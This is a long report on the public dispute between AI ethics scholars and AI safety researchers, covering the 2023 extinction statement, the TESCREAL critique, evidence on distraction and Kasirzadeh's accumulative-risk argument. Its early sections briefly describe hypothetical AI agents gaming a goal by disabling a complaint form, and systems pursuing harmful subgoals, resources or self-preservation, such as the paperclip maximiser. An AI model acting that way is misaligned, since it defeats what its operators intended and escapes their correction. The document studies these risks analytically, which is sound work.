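# AI ethics scholars, present harms and accumulative existential risk

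## Two communities and the 2023 statement on extinction

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Researchers in AI ethics mainly study the social harms and injustices of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of the workers who label data. Many of them publish at two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Researchers in AI safety mainly study how to prevent AI from behaving dangerously or being misused, often with future, more capable systems in mind. Some warn that AI could end humanity. Many ethics scholars distrust that warning, and the two communities have quarrelled over it in public since 2023.

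In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed that everyday harms from AI could build up until society collapses beyond recovery, which would link the two communities' concerns. This raises three separate questions: whether harms could accumulate in this way, whether ethics scholars believe they could, and whether the two communities must agree on this before they can work together. Most of the disagreements between the communities were already visible in May 2023.

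### What each community studies

The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies faces by gender. It misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8% of the time, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). One reason was that developers had trained such systems on too few Black and brown faces. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a false match by face-recognition software. They held her for eleven hours, and she later sued. This is a typical problem in AI ethics, where software makes errors that fall mostly on people who already have the least protection, and an institution trusts the output anyway.

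A typical problem in AI safety is the badly specified goal. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to bring customer complaints down to zero, and the agent disables the complaint form. This meets the stated goal without doing what the company wanted. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks this sort of error could lead to catastrophe. In his view, once AI systems act in the real world, a system more intelligent than people could misread its instructions, or adopt subgoals that serve its target but do far too much harm.

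In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. Safety research tends to be utilitarian and counts the interests of future generations, while ethics research gives priority to the people who carry the heaviest burdens now. Bristow and colleagues argue that one of the root disagreements is factual. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will make it possible to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics scholars generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the remaining disagreement follows from this, including how to divide funding and whether the people giving the warnings are sincere.

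These descriptions are of typical members, and many people fit neither. In the AIES version of their paper, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas refer to "two overlapping communities". Members of both doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. The names "ethics" and "safety" are also misleading, since a wrongful arrest is surely a safety issue for the person arrested, and protecting future generations is an ethical aim.

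*Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already do to people, such as biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation and exploited labour. *Existential risk* is the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential to thrive. A collapse of civilisation would therefore be existential if the survivors could never rebuild it, even though the species lived on. The definition covers any cause and any speed, so it includes both a machine seizing control in an afternoon and a decline over decades, provided that humanity could never recover.

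### Hinton's remark about Gebru

Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, though Google maintains that she resigned. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award for pioneering work on neural networks, left Google to warn about AI. He told CNN's Jake Tapper, in an interview reported by Jennifer Korn, that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on machines that were getting smarter than people. Asked about Gebru, he said that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of these machines taking over.

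Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, criticised Hinton's remark in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She called it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms are existential, and said she heard in the remark "Those aren't existential to *me*", from a man with millions of dollars. Whittaker had organised protests inside Google against a military contract. She says the company forced her out in 2019; Google says she chose to leave. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was also upset with Hinton, for not speaking out during his decade of influence at Google, above all after Gebru's departure.

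Hinton and Whittaker used "existential" in different senses. For Whittaker, a harm is existential if it threatens the existence or livelihood of the people it affects. Hinton meant a threat to humanity as a whole, as in the definition above. By that definition, he was right that a biased classifier alone is not an existential risk, but this does not mean that bias matters less or that many such harms together could never amount to one. When Rolling Stone India asked whether he stood by the remark, Hinton kept his ranking but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

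Bristow and colleagues collect examples of contempt from both sides. Some safety advocates dismissed the concerns of ethics scholars as "pet issues" or arguments about status, and some ethics scholars called the fear of extinction a fetish, a pseudo-religion or fearmongering.

### The statement of 30 May 2023

Four weeks after Hinton's interview, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that people were already discussing many important and urgent risks from AI but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. They intended the statement to make that easier and to show experts who took those risks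 seriously how many others did too.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Hinton and Bengio headed the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of the three leading AI companies, also signed. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not. Signatories from well outside the industry included the environmentalist Bill McKibben. People close to AI ethics also signed, among them Kasirzadeh and Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI.

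The statement was deliberately short. In March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a longer letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which drew criticism from several directions. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". The statement therefore gives no cause, date or remedy. This allowed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks that advanced AI will kill everyone by default, to sign it alongside Altman, who was building advanced AI. The statement also mentions only extinction, although existential risk includes unrecoverable collapse as well. Scholars who rejected it in the following days were not rejecting the idea that such a collapse could happen slowly, because nobody had put that idea to them.

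The organisers mentioned present harms in the press release but not in the statement itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address the negative impacts people already felt. Hendrycks gave "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as examples of immediate risks. Citing Covid-19, he also argued that society should build its institutions before a danger arrives. He said in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that it would be reckless to ignore present harms, and also reckless to attend only to them. His examples of immediate risks overlap only partly with the concerns of AI ethics, as they leave out discrimination and exploited labour, two of the field's central subjects.

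### The first reactions

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted the same day that people should worry about the real harms that corporations do "in the name of 'A.I.'", not about Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films (Meyer, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, 2023). In another tweet, which Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she compared the signatories to villains who shout about a monster to hide their own practices, and recommended that everyone "make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask". She explained her view most fully in VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, where she said that the statement makes the technology look far more powerful than it is and turns attention away from harms such as biases reproduced at scale, oppressive surveillance and the theft of creative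 work.

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to comparing AI with pandemics and climate change. She told VICE that those are hurting millions of people now, "whereas the risk of AI destroying humanity is very hypothetical", and that the comparison misleads the public. The signatories had compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change, but her point about pandemics still applies. She too suspected a deliberate tactic, arguing that companies like OpenAI would rather discuss the end of the world than data consent, the legality of their systems or the falsehoods those systems produce.

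Whittaker doubted the signatories' good faith. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, she said "We'll know it isn't just theater when they quit their jobs" and unplug the data centres. In her view, they were among the few people able to stop the work, yet they were calling on someone else to act. She likened them to an American president who pleads for somebody to issue an executive order.

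The week before the statement appeared, Fortune (2023) reported Gebru's view that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. Her research institute, DAIR, responded to the statement by reissuing its answer to the March letter. It argued that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

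Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, shared the suspicion that talk of extinction gives companies cover. Unlike the others, he added on Twitter that if AI does threaten humanity, it does so by "accelerating existing trends" in inequality, unreliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. Fast Company rightly printed the remark as one more criticism of the statement. It also comes close to the idea that Kasirzadeh developed into an argument a year later, though a single conditional sentence on Twitter is weak evidence of what Calo believed.

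The philosopher Lazar and the computer scientists Howard and Narayanan replied to the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They allow that some future system might go rogue and wipe out humanity, but deny that preventing this should be a global priority. If the signatories believe that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they argue, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to national governments. If the signatories instead believe that runaway AI still needs a major scientific advance that nobody can foresee, as Lazar and colleagues suspect most of them do, then harms that AI already causes or will soon cause should take priority, because people can reduce them now.

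The dilemma leaves out a third position, that the danger is some years away but adequate safeguards also take years to build. This is roughly what Hendrycks meant by his comparison with Covid-19. Lazar and colleagues also make arguments that do not depend on the dilemma. They argue that whatever a rogue AI might do, a rogue human with AI's help could do sooner and is more likely to do. They add that the regulations industry leaders had proposed against future rogue systems would cement those leaders' own power, and that a society unwilling to do the hard work on present harms gives little reason for confidence that it will cope with later ones. They recommend institutions that reduce existing risks and also prepare for new ones, which many safety researchers could support.

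Journalists soon began to write of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. Bender (2023), in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, rejected the word. In the opening, which OODA Loop reposted, she argues that a schism splits something that was once whole, and that the two groups never were. She places people with "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" on one side and people who study actual harms on the other. The separate origins that Bristow and colleagues describe support her account of the history, but the signatures of Croak and Kasirzadeh suggest that by 2023 the groups were less clearly divided than she claimed.

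### Four objections

The critics agreed in disliking the statement, but they made at least four different claims against it:

1. The risk is not real.
2. The risk is real, but other harms are more urgent.
3. The people who warn of it are serving their own interests.
4. To frame the dangers of AI in terms of extinction does damage in itself.

These objections are independent, so answering one does not answer the others. Most critics held several at once, which is partly why the debate has been hard to follow.

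Bender denies that the risk is real. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near at hand. If she is right, it is unclear what "extinction from AI" refers to. Whittaker instead told Fast Company that she saw no evidence that large machine-learning models have "the spark of consciousness". This does not address the safety researchers' worry, since Bengio's scenario requires a capable system with the wrong goal, not a conscious one. Her other point, that people can still unplug the servers, does address it, but assumes that they would notice the danger in time. Bristow and colleagues record safety researchers' complaint that ethics scholars tend to dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments.

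Lazar and colleagues hold that the risk may be real but is less urgent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise argues that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but that researchers with limited resources should deal with more pressing harms first. The strength of this argument depends on when it is made. In May 2023 it rested on the belief that runaway AI would require a scientific breakthrough, and in July 2025 Brookings could still point to evidence that progress had slowed. Progress has been fast since then, so anyone making the argument today needs a new estimate of how much time is left.

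Whittaker, Luccioni and Baker all charged the signatories with self-interest. A self-interested warning can still be true, but the motive is a good reason to look hard at the regulations that the person proposes. The charge fits Altman, who had a company to promote, better than Hinton, who had given up his post, or McKibben, who had spent decades on another cause. Some critics also attack the ideas behind AI safety, which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group under the acronym TESCREAL. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did the first thing on Whittaker's list by resigning. His resignation post brought the extinction debate to a mass audience in September 2026, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

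The objection to the framing has several versions. The most common is the *distraction claim*, that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Bender adds that such talk advertises the product. DAIR's insistence on "the acts of people and corporations" suggests a further worry, that stories about rogue machines let the companies that build and sell them escape blame. These are claims about the effects of such talk, so they could be correct even if the risk of extinction is real, and establishing them requires evidence about budgets, news coverage and laws.

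## The case against the existential-risk framing

Gebru and Torres's criticism of AI safety began with the question of why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but it roughly means a system that matches human ability across most tasks. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they argue that seven connected ideologies drive the race for AGI and that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They add that the race harms people now, while its language of safety shields the companies from blame. Torres spent ten years in the movement and once worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

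### Seven ideologies and their ancestry

The two authors explained the acronym in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation held in 2023. It stands for:

- *Transhumanism*, the project of using technology to enhance people radically, until they become "posthuman".
- *Extropianism*, the first organised form of modern transhumanism, which was libertarian and wanted to build new technology fast.
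- *Singularitarianism*, which looks forward to the "singularity", usually the point at which an AI begins to improve itself and soon leaves human intelligence far behind.
- *Cosmism*, which in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel would have our descendants spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- *Rationalism*, here the name of a largely online community that tries to improve human reasoning.
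- *Effective altruism*, which uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.
- *Longtermism*, which treats the very long-term future as a key moral priority or, in its radical form, as the key priority.

The grouping started as a convenience. The authors could not introduce the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the idea of existential risk, without explaining that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, worked closely with Goertzel, had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Other people required similar lists. But the paper also claims that the seven ideologies belong together. Jaiswal (2025) writes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, that they share historical roots, many members, an expectation of either utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes,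 and the support of some very rich people.

The lineage includes two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton, who wrote in the wake of Darwin. Its followers hoped to improve the population over generations by encouraging people with "desirable" traits to have children and preventing others from doing so. Second-wave eugenics relies instead on technologies such as genetic engineering, which might alter people within a single generation. First-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, which links the two waves. Among them was the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British Eugenics Society who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. They reasoned that if humanity could perfect itself, it might also go beyond itself. The organised transhumanist movement of the late 1980s combined this aim with second-wave methods. AGI later became the favoured method because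 a superintelligent machine could do the re-engineering.

Gebru and Torres say that the old attitudes survived along with the aim. Interviewed by Midlane (2025) in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres points out that Bostrom once listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks, by which he meant that less intelligent people might have more children than others. Torres also cites a founding text of longtermism in which Nick Beckstead argued for prioritizing saving lives in rich countries because people there are better placed to influence the far future. Several leading figures have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*.

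Longtermist arithmetic makes present harms look small. By one estimate, 10<sup>58</sup> people, most of them digital, could live in the accessible universe. If each counts equally, cutting the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would be worth 10<sup>18</sup> lives, over a hundred million times the present population. The 1.3 billion people whom Torres counts as living in multidimensional poverty are a tiny number by comparison. Torres thinks this appeals to billionaires because it excuses them from caring about the poor. Whatever their motives, one can reject the arithmetic because it lets a guess about the distant future outweigh almost anything that happens to people alive today.

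### How the race for AGI does harm

Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains at most half of the AGI race. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had moved in TESCREAL circles, co-founded DeepMind because they thought superintelligence would be the pivotal event in human history. OpenAI and Anthropic followed, with money from people who held similar beliefs. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* puts more weight on commerce and describes how companies revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Both accounts could be right, since founders may believe in AGI while their companies also use it in marketing.

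Jaiswal describes four harms that the paper attributes to the race. A system that is supposed to perform any task has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. Such systems consume enormous amounts of data and energy, and the environmental damage and unsafe outputs mostly harm marginalised groups. As datasets grow, developers understand them less well. Describing the systems as if they were human draws attention away from how companies treat workers and users. At the Truthdig event, Gebru mentioned the Kenyan workers who had filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said that five months of the work left him in such a state that he lost his family.

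The paper's last argument, about safety, is that a company that presents AGI as a danger to humanity can describe itself as humanity's protector, and so gain trust and influence while it sells unsafe products and centralises power. Gebru gave the example of Elon Musk, who in her account predicts apocalypse whenever a company he cannot control pulls ahead in AGI, and then starts his own. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause while he was setting up xAI. This argument is the most persuasive part of the paper, and it does not depend on the claims about eugenics. It also does not require the warnings to be false or insincere, since a company may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still use that fear to avoid scrutiny of its labour practices.

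Gebru and Torres recommend building "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the First Monday special issue that published their paper, gave Hendrix the example of a system built only to diagnose disease. Its developers could specify which patients and diseases it covers, decide how many cases it may miss, and check whether it misses more in one group than in another. They could not write a specification that covers everything people ask of a chatbot.

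The proposal would make many systems easier to test, but a narrow purpose does not make a system safe. The face-recognition software that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest had a well-defined task and a measurable error rate. A hospital could test a general-purpose model thoroughly for one use, though its other uses would remain untested. The remedy therefore requires rules about who may use a system and for what, as well as a different approach to engineering.

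### What the ancestry proves

Galton also introduced correlation and regression to statistics, and researchers use them every day without sharing his views on breeding. An idea's origins can be a good reason to examine it again, especially if its supporters benefit from it, but they cannot show that it is false. The usual argument for fearing superintelligence is that almost any final goal would give a system reasons to acquire resources, become more intelligent and preserve itself, and that people might then be in its way. This argument includes no claims about heredity or posthumans. To refute it, a critic has to show that nobody can build such systems or that they would not behave this way.

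The authors have a partial answer. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, says that the framework concerns the root causes of the AGI race. If so, the paper explains why people are building AGI, and ancestry is relevant to that explanation. But Torres made a stronger claim to Hendrix, that almost nobody would be talking about AGI today without these ideologies. This is hard to reconcile with the history of the field. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace the ambition of human-level AI back at least to the Dartmouth conference proposal of 1955, more than thirty years before the organised transhumanist movement. Gebru sees eugenicist undertones in that period too, but this would be a separate line of descent.

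Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. They presented their paper at the ethics conference AIES and agree with Gebru and Torres on much else, including the racist and ableist history of intelligence testing. They point to how widely definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed with a co-author to test whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, whereas a definition by Morris and colleagues excludes physical tasks. People who define AGI so differently may also disagree about its purpose.

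Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory in a 2023 essay, and complained that it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the groups share some assumptions but doubts that we learn much about any of them from the label. Effective altruism, for example, owes much to Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor, and many of its members still give mainly to global health. Torres's claim to Midlane that all the other ideologies emerged from the transhumanist movement hardly fits these members.

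Gebru and Torres anticipated part of this. They concede in their paper that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to these worldviews, and that some may not realise how close their own views are. Torres adds that the movement's power matters more than its size. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that Gebru's institute, DAIR, published about the paper, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and the "accelerationists" who want to build AI as fast as possible have nearly identical visions of the future. But the two groups recommend opposite policies, which matters a great deal to regulators.

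Hinton and Bengio fit the thesis worst. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that neither had belonged to the bundle. She suggested that it had reached them through other people: Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. They may have come to the subject this way, but a scientist can hear an argument from an enthusiast and then judge it on its merits. A theory that counts every new believer as a convert to a "secular religion" excludes that possibility. The bundle helps explain how some of the AGI companies began and who funded them, but it is little help in judging whether their critics in AI safety are right.

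### What Torres and Gebru think about extinction

A person can reject the ideology and still fear the technology, as Torres has at times done. In *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, Tangermann reported on an earlier Washington Post article in which Torres argued that a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity. Tangermann's headline used the word "likely", but Torres had only called extinction possible.

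By 2025 Torres had more doubts. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) is "quite skeptical" of the case made by "AI doomers" and dismisses a much-discussed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues as mostly science fiction, arguing that every added detail makes a story more believable but less probable. This is a fair objection to that scenario, but a weaker one to the general danger, because the chance of catastrophe is the combined chance of all the ways it could happen.

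In the same article, Torres gives a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on longtermism. On what Torres calls a "further-loss" view, extinction is bad partly because it would prevent all future people and achievements. Torres holds, with some qualifications, an "equivalence" view, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would involve. On this view, extinction would not be bad if everyone freely decided to have no children, but a machine killing more than eight billion people would be the worst possible catastrophe. Torres supports measures to prevent such catastrophes. Small probabilities still matter on the equivalence view, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

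Torres also suspects that the two sides mean different things by "human extinction". Some longtermists count any descendants with sufficient moral status, including digital ones, as human. On that definition, machines could replace our species without humanity going extinct. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recounts how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. An October 2025 Truthdig review, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern about safety. Even if the accusation is correct, people who want to preserve *Homo sapiens* and people who hope for posthumans can agree that an uncontrolled AI should not kill everyone.

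Gebru has been more dismissive. At the Truthdig event she recalled hearing, more than ten years earlier, that even a tiny chance of a murderous superintelligence made AI the most important cause, because so many future people were at stake. She found this ridiculous. Her objection was to multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number, which many philosophers also distrust. But people who now warn of existential risk often rely on much larger probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, estimates a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Gebru's objection does not apply to that estimate, which has to be judged on the evidence about AI.

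### Does talk of extinction distract?

On the day the Center for AI Safety released its 2023 statement, Torres made the distraction claim in tweets collected in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023). Torres wrote that marginalised groups lose if AGI kills everyone, but that they also lose if the money goes to preventing hypothetical disasters, because society will continue to ignore them. Torres added that the elite cares about extinction because it would affect the elite too.

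The best direct evidence concerns the general public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments in PNAS in 2025, with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried participants considerably more. This counts strongly against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or disinformation.

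In 2025, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction argument, which they treat as one of three popular arguments against taking existential risk seriously. They found too little evidence for its central premise, that attention to existential risk takes attention away from present harms. The argument also requires that this loss outweigh whatever the attention to existential risk achieves. Even if distraction were proven, some diversion of resources might be justified if the risk were substantial.

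However, a reader can worry about extinction and wrongful arrests at once, whereas a regulator with twenty investigators has to drop some cases and an editor has only one front page. Jian-Hua Zhu proposed in 1992 that issues compete for limited space on the agenda, the set of issues that the public and politicians regard as important, so that one gains only at the expense of others. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that people who worried more about the virus did not worry less about climate change, but that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose. The experiments on AI measured the effect on worry, while the distraction claim is mostly about attention.

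The two kinds of AI risk do not obviously compete as Covid-19 and climate change did. A minister alarmed by a story about superintelligence may ask officials for a briefing on AI, and the briefing may well cover discrimination. In December 2023 Erich Grunewald looked for signs of distraction in new policies, search interest, the social-media followings of ethics advocates and the funding of organisations that work on present harms. He concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, for example, dealt with civil rights and workers as well as dangerous capabilities.

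Grunewald published his findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that Gebru and Torres accuse of causing the distraction, so its readers had reason to welcome the result. The figures are still useful, but they show only that concern about present harms did not visibly fall. Interest in all aspects of AI grew rapidly in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and funding for ethics research might have grown faster without the warnings about extinction.

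Critics can point to money spent on influence. Jacob Metcalf, the other editor of the special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and asked how much "oxygen" this takes up. In the same discussion, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed said that philanthropy from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to work on AI safety, and that some of them saw the money as an ordinary grant. Such spending can steer what staff and professors work on, but neither example shows that it reduced work on discrimination or labour. Testing this would require tracking how the work of congressional offices, funders and newsrooms changed after they took up existential risk, and comparing those changes with changes at similar institutions that never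 did.

Such a comparison would still treat existential risk and present harms as separate budget items. If present harms can contribute to an existential catastrophe, some of the money spent on reducing them should count as spending on both.

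## How everyday harms could add up to an existential catastrophe

Whether present harms can contribute to an existential catastrophe depends partly on what such a catastrophe would look like. Toby Ord pictures "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total. Kasirzadeh calls this the conventional view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (preprint 2024; *Philosophical Studies* 2025) and argues that it overlooks another way such a catastrophe could happen.

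### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh uses the term *decisive risk* for the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system that keeps seizing the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible, until nobody can stop it.

*Accumulative risk* is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the ability of economies, institutions and infrastructure to absorb shocks and recover (their *systemic resilience*), until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

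An accumulative catastrophe would also have a last moment when people could prevent it, and Ord might call that moment decisive. The disagreement is about what could cause a catastrophe. If Kasirzadeh is right, a regulator trying to prevent the end of civilisation has to consider deepfakes and surveillance, which it could ignore if only a superintelligent machine could end civilisation.

She describes the process in four stages, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another:

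1. *Perturbation*. Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. *Propagation*. The fault spreads to other systems that depend on the model.
3. *Compounding*. Those systems build on the faulty output and magnify the error, and some of the damage feeds back to where it started.
4. *Catastrophic transition*. Past a critical threshold, one more small push changes the state of the whole system, as glass under growing pressure suddenly shatters.

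Power grids and financial markets behave like this. The failure of one power station can overload others, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated orders. Kasirzadeh extends the pattern to the world's economic, political and military systems. This is a big step, because engineers know which lines connect two power stations, but nobody has a comparable map of how unemployment in one country affects trust in elections in another.

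### The perfect storm MISTER

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In this world AI assistants manage much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into networked refrigerators and mirrors, and large networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the mass surveillance they once associated with authoritarian states, and people censor themselves in case someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted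 the taxes to pay for it, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. American-led and Chinese-centred blocs run separate technologies and financial systems.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people do not trust the authorities trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

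The trigger fits the theory awkwardly. Kasirzadeh says in her introduction that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster for any society. The story illustrates accumulation only if a healthier society would survive the same attack. That is plausible, since people who trust their government accept emergency measures more readily, but she does not argue for it. The pathogens play no part in the collapse, though an engineered pandemic might be a decisive catastrophe even without decades of erosion.

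Kasirzadeh concedes in a footnote that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications, and says that she chose those that could affect whole systems. Cyberattacks and disinformation could lead to catastrophe much more directly than the injustices that many AI ethics scholars study. Discriminatory profiling appears in the scenario under rights infringement, but the blackout and the wars would unfold much the same without it. The exploitation of data workers does not appear at all. A wrongful arrest like Porcha Woodruff's could contribute to the collapse only indirectly, for example if many such arrests destroyed trust in the police and people then ignored police instructions in an emergency.

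### A toy example

A toy example, with numbers invented for this report rather than taken from Kasirzadeh, makes the logic easier to check. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 and the society collapses if resilience falls to 40. AI harms remove 8 points a year. Repairs such as new laws, better security and retraining restore 5, so resilience falls by 3 points a year.

At the start, a 30-point shock is survivable because it lowers resilience from 100 to 70. Ten years later, without any dramatic event, resilience has fallen to 70, and the same shock takes it to 40. But if repair restores 8 points a year, resilience stays at 100 and this shock never causes a collapse.

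In general, if harms remove *h* points a year, repair restores *r* and the shock costs *s*, the society becomes vulnerable after (60 − *s*) / (*h* − *r*) years, provided that *h* is larger than *r*. With harms of 8 and a shock of 30, small differences in repair have large effects:

| Repair per year | Net loss per year | Years until the shock causes collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
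| 7 | 1 | 30 |
| 8 | 0 | never |

Even a long list of harms does not establish accumulative risk without evidence that AI does damage faster than societies repair it.

Societies regularly recover from shocks, as a run of technology outages in November 2026 illustrates. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. They appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. One communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. Flights then resumed, though more travel disruption followed. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that cybercriminals had caused them, and nobody has shown that they were part of a cascade.

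### Risk factors, polycrisis and disempowerment

Several other scholars connect ordinary AI harms to existential risk, but they make different claims, which need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that AI's present effects make other existential threats worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) defended it in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, presented at the AIES conference two years before Kasirzadeh's preprint. An *existential risk factor* is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens our ability to respond to one, a term they take from Ord. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons even if the war itself threatened nobody's survival outside the countries involved.

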